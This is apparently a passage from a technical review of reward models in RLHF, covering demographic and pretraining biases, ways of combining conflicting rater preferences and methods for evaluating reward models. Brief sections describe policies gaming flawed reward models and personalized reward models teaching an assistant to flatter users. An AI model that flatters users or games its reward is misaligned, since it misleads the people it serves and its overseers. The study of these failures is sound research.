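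The prefixes also affected the choice between different answers. Without a prefix, the model ranked the more popular comment first 79% of the time. When the researchers added "I am a woman." only to the less popular comment, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

To find the source of the bias, Kumar and colleagues tested seven base models on several Reddit forums. Before training, they asked each base model which of two answers was better. The models' preferences differed. Flan-T5, for example, favored "I am white." over "I am hispanic.", while Falcon favored the reverse. After training on the Reddit comparisons, the models' preferences became similar. All favored "I am a woman." over the other gender prefixes, and they tended to favor "I am black." over the other racial prefixes.

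Reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons showed a different pattern. They preferred answers without a gender prefix, and "I am white." usually scored higher than "I am black." Different base models developed similar preferences when trained on the same dataset, and those preferences changed with the dataset, so the data had a large influence. But the datasets differed in more than their raters. People wrote the Reddit comments, while a language model wrote the answers in Anthropic's data, where a claim to be a man or a woman would look out of place.

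The researchers also reduced the bias without collecting any new judgments. They made three copies of each comparison, added random prefixes to the answers, and kept the original winner. A reward model trained on these copies was much less affected by the prefixes and almost as accurate as before. Training with gender prefixes also reduced the effect of racial prefixes, though by less. The original comparisons probably contained too little evidence that such prefixes were irrelevant.

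### Values that come from pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the comparisons are the same but the base models differ. It builds on exhaustive token search, which gives a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. This finds the highest-scoring one-token answer, even if a language model would be unlikely to write it.

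An earlier study with this method included two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

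The 2026 paper tested this pattern more systematically on ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 27 differently worded questions about the best thing and 27 about the worst. The test scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists, to keep computation manageable. One dictionary divides words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family").

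When scoring answers to a question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The order reversed for a question about the worst thing. Cohen's d for these differences was 0.40 to 0.43. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in their shared vocabulary, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

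These ten models came from several developers, who used different data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models also had 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the base model.

Christian and colleagues next measured how likely the language models themselves were to give each word as an answer. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differed in the same way as the reward models. The versions that had only been pretrained did too, so earlier human feedback on the chat versions can't be the whole explanation.

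The difference between two language models can itself serve as a reward model. If p is the probability that Gemma gives an answer and q the probability that Llama gives it, then ln q − ln p is, up to scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This is the idea behind DPO. But the raw difference is dominated by tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted it:

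score = ½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

A token with p = 0.1 and q = 0.4 scores 0.35. A token with p = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻⁶ has a log-probability difference five times larger, but its weighted score is only 0.0000035. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models the researchers compared. The gap generally grew with model size.

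The most informative experiment trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings, so any consistent difference between them must come from the base models rather than the raters. Both reward models were trained for two epochs with LoRA and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

During training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap in agency and communion rankings narrowed at first, then stabilized about a third of the way through without closing. The researchers also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. The source of the comparisons made little difference, but more comparisons reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 seemed necessary to counteract it. Training for longer was probably not enough by itself, because the Skywork rankings had settled long before training ended.

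Reward models trained from a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, were more resistant to change. They favored communion even more than Gemma's did, and they still differed from both Llama's and Gemma's after about 100,000 comparisons. The gap between Llama and Gemma was also large in two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons with the method from *Regularizing Hidden States*. That method continues to train the model on text generation, which may also preserve the base model's values, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

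The retraining experiment measured one-word answers to a single question, using small models. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA might have removed more of the difference. The researchers also did not train a policy against their reward models. If they had, the base model's values could have entered twice, through the reward model and through the policy's starting point. Suppose the policy starts from the same model family as the reward model and favors answers about freedom by 2 to 1. If the reward model adds 0.1 points to those answers, the odds rise to 5.4 to 1 at β = 0.1.

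### Separating the three influences

The table sets out what each design can attribute to the raters, the base model, or the prompts and answers.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What the design can attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Group of raters | Set of answers, base models, number of ratings | A difference in policies to the raters' judgments |
| Sana and colleagues | Raters and their conversations | Base models | A difference in policies to raters, prompts and answers together |
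| Mire and colleagues | Dialect of the text | Each reward model | Lower scores to the rewritten text, without a cause in training |
| Elle | Reward model and demographic group | Survey questions | None of the three |
| Kumar and colleagues | Base model and dataset | Prefixes | A shared bias to the dataset as a whole |
| Christian and colleagues | Base model and amount of data | Raters, prompts, answers and training settings | A difference in word rankings to the base model |

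Kumar and colleagues found that training erased the differences between base models, while Christian and colleagues found that some of them survived. The results are compatible because comparisons constrain scores only where they contain relevant evidence. When either of two features, such as an extra step or extra length, could explain the raters' choices equally well, the base model may determine which one the reward model learns to reward. Raters of ordinary preference data would rarely have to choose between love and freedom, so a preference between them from pretraining could easily survive. The Reddit comparisons may have contained more evidence about how people describe themselves.

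The sizes of the effects can't be ranked either, because Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness in a policy's answers, while Christian and colleagues measured the ranks of single words. To compare the effects, researchers would have to vary both the raters and the base model and measure the same outcome. Suppose technicians' choices give apologetic answers an advantage of 0.2 points in a reward model based on Llama and 0.4 in one based on Gemma, while office workers' choices give 0.5 and 0.7. Switching from technicians to office workers then adds 0.3 points with either base model, and switching from Llama to Gemma adds 0.2 with either group of raters.

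Ali and colleagues' experiment has part of this structure, since they trained seven base models on each group's ratings. They combined the results to estimate the raters' effect, and the consistency of that effect suggests that it doesn't depend much on the base model. Measuring the influence of the prompts and answers as well would require each group to judge text that the other group had produced.

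## How can conflicting preferences be combined?

The helpdesk company has to train one policy that serves both technicians and office workers, even if they prefer different answers. A standard reward model fits one score per answer to everyone's choices at once, so it combines the two groups' preferences without anyone choosing how.

### What a single score does with disagreement

Suppose the company compares two answers about a broken printer. Answer A is a two-line instruction, and answer B explains every step. Each answer has a utility for each rater, which is how much it is worth to them on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Experienced users make up 60% of the raters and slightly prefer A, with a utility gap of 1. The other 40% are beginners who can't follow A, and they prefer B with a gap of 5.

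If all raters choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 · 5 − 0.6 · 1 = 1.4. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts out giving both answers equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time.

More comparisons don't help, because the choices don't show how large the gaps are. If the experienced users had the gap of 5 and the beginners the gap of 1, the company would collect the same data, but A would have the higher average utility, by 2.6. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward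 model's input, such as whether the rater is a beginner.

Raters reveal a little about how strong their preferences are when they sometimes choose the answer they like less. If each person in the example follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, experienced users choose A 73% of the time and beginners almost never do. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and B correctly gets the higher score. But choices reveal less about strength as preferences get stronger. With utility gaps of 3 and 15, raters nearly always choose the answer they prefer, so A wins 57% of the time and again gets the higher score despite its lower average utility.

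### Preference learning as a Borda count

With more than two answers, the score also depends on which other answers are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Leaving out constants,

Borda count of a = average, over the other answers b, of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, equal numbers for every pair, and a score that the fit can set freely for each answer.

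Suppose the company adds answer C, a copy of the long explanation with one step missing. Experienced users rank the answers A, B, C, and beginners rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding C, which nobody ranks first, has reversed the order of A and B. B now has the highest Borda count, and the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. A majority still prefers A to both B and C, which makes A the Condorcet winner in voting theory.

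Here the reversal happens to favor the answer with the higher average utility. But if C is instead a flawed copy of A, experienced users rank the answers A, C, B and beginners rank them B, A, C. A's Borda count is then 80% and B's is 40%. The company can therefore change the winner by changing which answers it samples, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the experienced users in the table claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop to 40%, and their favorite, A, would win with 60%. Paid raters probably rarely try this, but an organized group that wanted to influence a public chatbot might.

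Borda's rule can still be a reasonable approximation. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it orders answers by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Random lapses of attention could produce such deviations. The printer example doesn't meet these conditions, because the beginners prefer B much more strongly than the experienced users prefer A.

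How bad can the result get? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by what the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, with a factor k that sets how consistently people choose what they prefer. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

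(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about 2.5 at k = 5, where a person with the largest possible gap in utility between two answers chooses the better one 99.3% of the time. Whatever the training method, some population would therefore get only 40% of the average utility it could have had.

Standard RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about k when there is no limit on how far the policy can move. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k, and no function of k bounds it if the developer samples the two answers in a pair in a correlated way. The distortion of an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, stays at about k / 2 in all these settings. This method looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in head-to-head preference, so it would choose A from the three answers in the table. It is less sensitive to irrelevant answers than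 Borda's rule, but it can't recover strengths of preference that the data doesn't contain. These distortions are theoretical worst cases, and the typical loss with real users could be much smaller.

Voting theory also assumes a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that a language model can produce a vast range of related answers, and that the model changes as developers collect data. A policy might write a new answer about the printer that suits both groups, such as two lines followed by optional details, but a rule for choosing between A and B could not select it.

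### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one number. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread should mark answers that people judge differently. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility levels.

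They tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where raters followed different instructions for each half. To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between answers. The first version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on both together. The lower value on the combined data showed that the method had detected the conflict without being given the instructions that applied to each comparison.

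The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The second distributional version did so in 32.1% of pairs when they used the mean of its distribution, but in only 13.4% when they used the first percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from the cautious rule of using the first percentile, since the distributional version did somewhat worse than the ordinary model when they used the mean. Such a rule favors answers that hardly anyone objects to, which may be bland on contested questions.

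The spread is also hard to estimate. If A wins 60% of comparisons, a mean gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this ambiguity by adding two coarse quality labels to the comparisons, and reports better results than other methods. To use this method, the company would have to collect a second kind of judgment, which would have the inconsistencies of ratings on a scale.

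### Protecting the worst-off group

Other methods change the objective so that a majority can't outvote a minority. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group and train the policy to

maximize, over policies π, the lowest group average of r_g(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_g is the reward model of group g. If the developer doesn't know the groups, an algorithm finds them. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats. The developer still has to decide how many groups there are.

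In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different tastes. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of both predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. The policy trained on the 10:1 data beat the starting model 55.1% of the time by the first group's standards and 45.1% by the second's. The max-min policy beat it 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's.

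An ordinary policy trained on equal numbers from each group reached 56.0% and 52.0%, so balancing the data alone would have achieved part of the gain. GPT-4 judged responses to only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The clustering algorithm sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but real people rarely fall into two groups with uniform tastes.

Max-min also requires comparing scores across groups, which the data can't tell us how to do. In the printer example, suppose A is worth 1 to experienced users and nothing to beginners, while B is worth 5 to beginners and nothing to experienced users. The max-min policy gives A five times out of six, because both groups then average 0.83. Beginners gain so much from the occasional B that the policy mostly gives the answer that is worth nothing to them. As with the minimum of an ensemble, the arbitrary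 constant in each reward model's scores can also determine which group counts as worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model would remove that constant, but the company would still have to decide how much a point for one group is worth relative to a point for the other.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares groups by prediction loss instead of reward level. Its method builds on DPO and minimizes the loss of the group that the policy currently fits worst. During training, each group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, with an adjustment so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. The prompt also names the group, so the policy can learn different answers for different groups.

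In one experiment, a small language model, Gemma 2B, was trained on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The group-robust version of IPO, the variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap, had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-fitted country than standard IPO, and its losses varied less between countries. The survey answers were real people's opinions, but the winner in each training pair was the most popular option in that country, which removed disagreement within countries before training.

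An internally divided group has a high loss however well the model fits. If a group splits 50 to 50 on every question, its average log loss can't fall below 0.69, while for a group that splits 90 to 10 the minimum is 0.33. A worst-group objective could keep adding weight to the first group without being able to lower its loss. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances average against worst-group performance. They also found that the objective had no significant advantage when groups were equally large and equally hard to fit.

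### One reward model per person

Personalized reward models avoid assigning people to groups. An early example is the method of Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, which was a response to the poor results of averaged rewards for subgroups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called LoRe, which represents each person's reward as a mixture of K shared reward functions:

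score for person n = w₁ · V₁(x, y) + … + w_K · V_K(x, y)

Each person has their own weights, which can't be negative and add up to 1. For the helpdesk, one function might reward brevity and another might reward including every step. The company would need only enough comparisons from a new customer to estimate that customer's weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* then uses the personalized models as a jury, so that personal rewards contribute to a collective decision.

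Estimates for one person are noisy, and *PEBS* applies a classical remedy called shrinkage. It fits a straight line that converts the shared reward model's scores into each person's ratings, then moves that person's slope and baseline towards the population average:

adjusted value = ω · personal estimate + (1 − ω) · population average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the uncertainty of one person's estimate. If τ² is 1 and V is 3, the personal estimate gets a weight of 0.25.

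A single line fitted to everyone predicted the 0–100 ratings of 1,394 PRISM participants with a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.3. Much of the gain comes from learning that some people give higher ratings in general, so it appears even when the reward scores are scrambled. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers a person prefers stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope doesn't change the order of answers. The method therefore corrects for differences in how people use the scale, but it can't learn that beginners want B.

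The same study tested whether demographic data could replace personal data. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with people's fitted lines, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in their baselines. This weakens the case for defining groups by demographics, at least for differences in rating style.

Personalization methods have had limited success in tests that do measure how they rank answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to real users' questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. For each pair, Google's language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met criteria specific to the user and one that avoided them. Four personalization methods, trained on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, ranked 49% to 68% of pairs correctly, depending on the method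 and topic. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained from the same base ranked 58% to 61% correctly. Two of the four methods clearly beat it on lifestyle and society, but none did so on the arts.

Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 72% to 76%, without seeing any information about the user. It had written the answers, which may have helped. Human annotators rated the losing answers somewhat less helpful in general, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the winning answers, so a model could rank many pairs correctly without knowing the user's tastes. Each user contributed only one question, which put methods that learn from repeated choices at a disadvantage.

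*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained small reward models to predict human ratings of personalized answers. Their rankings correlated with the human ones at only about 0.3, roughly the same as those of much larger language models used as judges. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another and rated answers personalized for other people, so the low correlation partly reflects the difficulty of judging on someone else's behalf.

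**Personalization and flattery.** A reward model that learns one person's tastes can also learn that the person likes agreement. Suppose a user chooses the agreeing answer 80% of the time, while raters in general choose it 56% of the time. Personalizing the model then raises the reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers from 0.24 to 1.39. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by about a million instead of 11. Ghafouri and colleagues warn of a health assistant that learns what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Personal feedback would teach such an assistant more precisely what each patient finds comforting.

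A developer could limit flattery by personalizing only some properties, such as length and level of detail, and using one shared reward for accuracy. Shrinkage would also pull estimates of unusual tastes towards the average, although less as a user supplies more data. No experiment directly shows that either measure reduces flattery, and both require someone to decide which of a user's preferences the system should ignore.

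Ghafouri and colleagues also object to personalizing before checking that a rater's choices are stable. They recommend clearer instructions when two raters disagree only because they interpret the criteria differently. Personalization suits raters who understand the question the same way but want different things.

### Changing who supplies the comparisons

A developer can also keep the ordinary reward model and weight the raters' comparisons to match the customers. If experienced users are 60% of the raters but 45% of the customers, the developer can count each of their comparisons 0.75 times and each of the beginners' 1.375 times. B then wins 55% of the weighted comparisons and gets the higher score. If 60% of the customers are experienced, weighting changes nothing, and A still gets the higher score despite its lower average utility.

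Weighting also magnifies noise. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the customers but supplied only 10 of 1,000 comparisons. Each of those 10 must count ten times, and the 95% confidence interval for how often the group prefers an answer could extend about 31 percentage points in either direction. The only real solution is to recruit more members of the group. The lottery experiment by Sana and colleagues suggests that a small representative pool can work better than a larger one, although the experiment changed the conversations as well as the raters.

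Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider how to spend a limited budget for human labels. Language models simulate individual people and label the comparisons. The simulations are less accurate for some people than for others, so the developer buys human labels where they matter most. A welfare function sets how much weight each person's label quality gets. When it prioritized a designated group and people whom the models simulated poorly, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between policies trained only on simulated labels and policies trained only on true ones, measured by how well the policies predicted people's preferences on average. The tests used six role-play collections and survey data from four regions, but people did not judge the finished policies' answers.

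Asking each rater for more than one comparison would help too. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50 to 50, as if everyone had chosen at random. Rankings of all three answers would reveal the two groups, because B would always come second. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that ternary preferences, not just binary comparisons, are necessary when a developer can't observe how raters differ.

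### Which views should count?

With better data, a developer can learn what people want and how strongly, but choosing a rule for combining their preferences is still a value judgment. A utilitarian would maximize average utility and give everyone B. An egalitarian would look first at whoever is worst off. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Conitzer and colleagues that treats aggregation as a normative decision, and adds that even methods designed for diversity can select one answer where several would be acceptable.

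*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two decisions that developers often merge. The first is how the model should respond to disagreement. It can present the range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), adopt a perspective on request (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people would (distributional pluralism). The second is whose judgments define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. In the printer example, a steerable assistant could remove the conflict by asking customers whether they want the short version. Asking the user doesn't remove the conflict when the answer affects third parties, as with a request for private information about a neighbor.

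A representative pool doesn't settle the second decision either. Most people in it may share a misconception about medicine or want the assistant to demean a minority. The developer can exclude facts and basic rights from the vote, but then someone has to draw that boundary, and people disagree about where it belongs. Voting rules can also combine opinions about the boundary, but only after someone has decided who gets a vote.

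## How can a flawed reward model be detected?

Developers can look for flaws before training the policy by testing the reward model on answers whose ranking they know. They can also look during training by examining what the policy has learned to write. The simplest test is to measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

How to interpret a reward model's test accuracy depends on which comparisons the developer holds out. When raters rank several answers to a prompt, a random split would put some of the resulting pairs in the training data and the rest in the test, so the reward model would have trained on most of the test answers. Holding out whole prompts prevents this, but the test answers still come from the same language models as the training answers, and the same raters ranked both.

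Suppose the helpdesk company tries four ways of holding out comparisons:

| Held out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 78% |
| Whole prompts | 74% |
| Whole prompts and some raters | 72% |
| Whole prompts and some language models | 63% |

The small drop for new raters suggests that the raters have similar tastes. The large drop for new language models suggests that the reward model relies on writing style, the shortcut that Verhoeven and colleagues found in PRISM.

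The held-out comparisons could also be harder, for example if the new language models write answers of similar quality. To check, the company can train another reward model on different answers from those language models, then test it on the same comparisons. If it reaches 73%, difficulty can't explain the drop. Counterfactual memorization applies the same logic to single pairs.

Small differences in accuracy mean little. With 1,000 independent test comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.7 percentage points in either direction.

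### *RewardBench 2*

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same answers. Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety, and many come from existing tests of language models. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. New prompts matter because sharing prompts with the tests of the finished policy could make a benchmark seem to predict the policy's quality better than it does.

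Most items in the new benchmark have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. The table shows how the developers determined which answers were correct. It also shows the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose average of 84.1 was the highest in the paper.

| Subject | What the reward model should prefer | How the developers decided | Score |
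|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The answer without factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | The answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding one letter | A program checked the rule | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | Compliance or refusal, whichever is appropriate | Written criteria, then a manual check | 96.7 |
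| Focus | The answer that addresses the question | A language model wrote the off-topic answers on purpose | 98.4 |
| Ties | Any correct answer over any incorrect one | A manual check | 81.2 |

The ties subject also tests the size of score gaps. For a prompt asking for a color of the rainbow, a reward model might score "red" 2.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 1.0. Both correct answers rank above the incorrect one, but the gap between "red" and "green" (0.8) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.2). Training on these scores would push a policy more strongly toward saying "red" every time than away from saying "brown".

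Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, partly because the new one compares each correct answer with three incorrect ones instead of one. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the correct answer above all three incorrect ones only 73% of the time. Scores from the two formats therefore aren't comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 with four answers, while *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.1% for the same model on pairs from the same benchmark.

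Because the correct answers don't depend on what raters chose, the benchmark can reveal some biases that a test on held-out comparisons would miss. If raters consistently chose confident falsehoods, a reward model that learned this preference would do well on their held-out comparisons and badly on factuality. The benchmark can't reveal biases in tone or taste, which have no correct answer.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

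An early controlled test came from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the training labels at random for each. Every model served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated

share of possible gain = gold gain from training on the proxy / gold gain from training on the gold reward

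The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies usually gave better policies, but policies trained on proxies of similar accuracy sometimes differed widely. The errors in this experiment came from random label reversals, so it provides little evidence about reward models that differ in systematic biases.

How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on which answers the test compared. For best-of-n, the most predictive tests compared middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, they compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because PPO moves the policy further, to answers near the top of the ranking. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations only slightly.

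Another 2024 benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found that among the best reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Developers may have tuned their models to that benchmark, which would make its scores less informative.

*RewardBench 2* predicts best-of-n results much better. In its tests, 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers to each question, with questions from seven evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of their chosen answers was 0.87.

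Benchmark scores only roughly predicted how good a policy PPO would produce. The developers trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. But some with high scores produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. The paper therefore recommends copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

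### Equal accuracy, different policies

Two reward models with the same accuracy can lead a policy in opposite directions. Suppose the helpdesk assistant has ten possible answers to a question, with true quality from 1 to 10, and starts by giving each one 10% of the time. The ten answers form 45 pairs.

- Reward model P puts the worst answer first and ranks the other nine correctly. It gets the nine pairs that contain the worst answer wrong, for an accuracy of 80%.
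- Reward model Q puts the best answer first but the second-best last, and it swaps the two worst. It also gets nine pairs wrong.

If each step down the ranking lowers the score by 0.5 and the KL coefficient β is 0.5, the optimal policy gives the top-ranked answer 63% of the time, the next one 23%, and so on. Average quality falls from 5.5 to 4.1 with P but rises to 9.1 with Q. Both policies have the same average score and the same KL divergence from the starting model (1.26 nats), so neither measure would reveal the difference. Quality falls with P because of the error at the top of its ranking, while Q's errors involve answers that the policy rarely gives after training.

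The size of the score gaps matters too. If a third reward model ranks all ten answers correctly but separates them by only 0.005 points, average quality rises only to about 5.6.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this effect in reinforcement learning. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. When this variance is low, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, because nearly all its answers earn the same score. The paper proves that the training time needed to raise the gold reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

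(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights and used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five proxies, varying how many of the comparisons contained the policy's own answers. They also made an artificial reward model that kept the gold model's ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores. They put all scores on a common scale.

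| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking with narrow gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

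Training on the artificial reward model with the perfect ranking raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the experiment included the artificial model. During the first epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner than those from the gold reward and could turn into losses.

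High variance in a reward model's scores speeds up training but doesn't ensure that gold reward improves. When Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in its own score without a matching increase in gold reward. Which of the four models worked best also depended on the policy. Developers should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on answers from the policy they plan to train.

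The 59% accuracy in the third row also shows that a public benchmark can be misleading. That reward model was the most accurate of the five proxies on other models' answers but the least accurate on the policy's answers. The paper reports that reward models with this combination tended to cause gaming.

Later tests confirm that accuracy is an incomplete guide. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes and found that a higher *RewardBench* score did not always lead to a better chat model. Ma and colleagues studied reward models that predict individual tastes. Their benchmark's ranking correlated at only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, though two other benchmarks did worse.

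Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write an explanation before choosing an answer. The two models were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train the same policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed across general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests.

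Lai and colleagues suggest that RRM-32B often chose the right answer for the wrong reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices came with an explanation that missed the main reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The measure may favor models that reason like Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations, judged whether other explanations matched them, and had a rate of only 5.6% itself. A model's written explanation also may not reveal what caused its choice.

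### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

A developer can test for a particular shortcut by rewriting an answer without changing its meaning or quality, then scoring it again. *reWordBench*, discussed earlier, uses this approach, as do Kumar and colleagues' tests with identity prefixes. Exhaustive token search examines one-word answers directly.

Comparing accuracy before and after rewriting can miss reversed rankings. If rewriting turns 10 correct rankings in 100 into wrong ones and 10 wrong ones into correct ones, accuracy stays the same although the model has reversed a fifth of its rankings. It is better to count reversals and compare the change in score with the typical gaps between answers' scores. Suppose rewording shifts an answer's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. A pair with a gap of 0.3 then reverses 27% of the time, while a pair with a gap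 of 1.5 almost never does.

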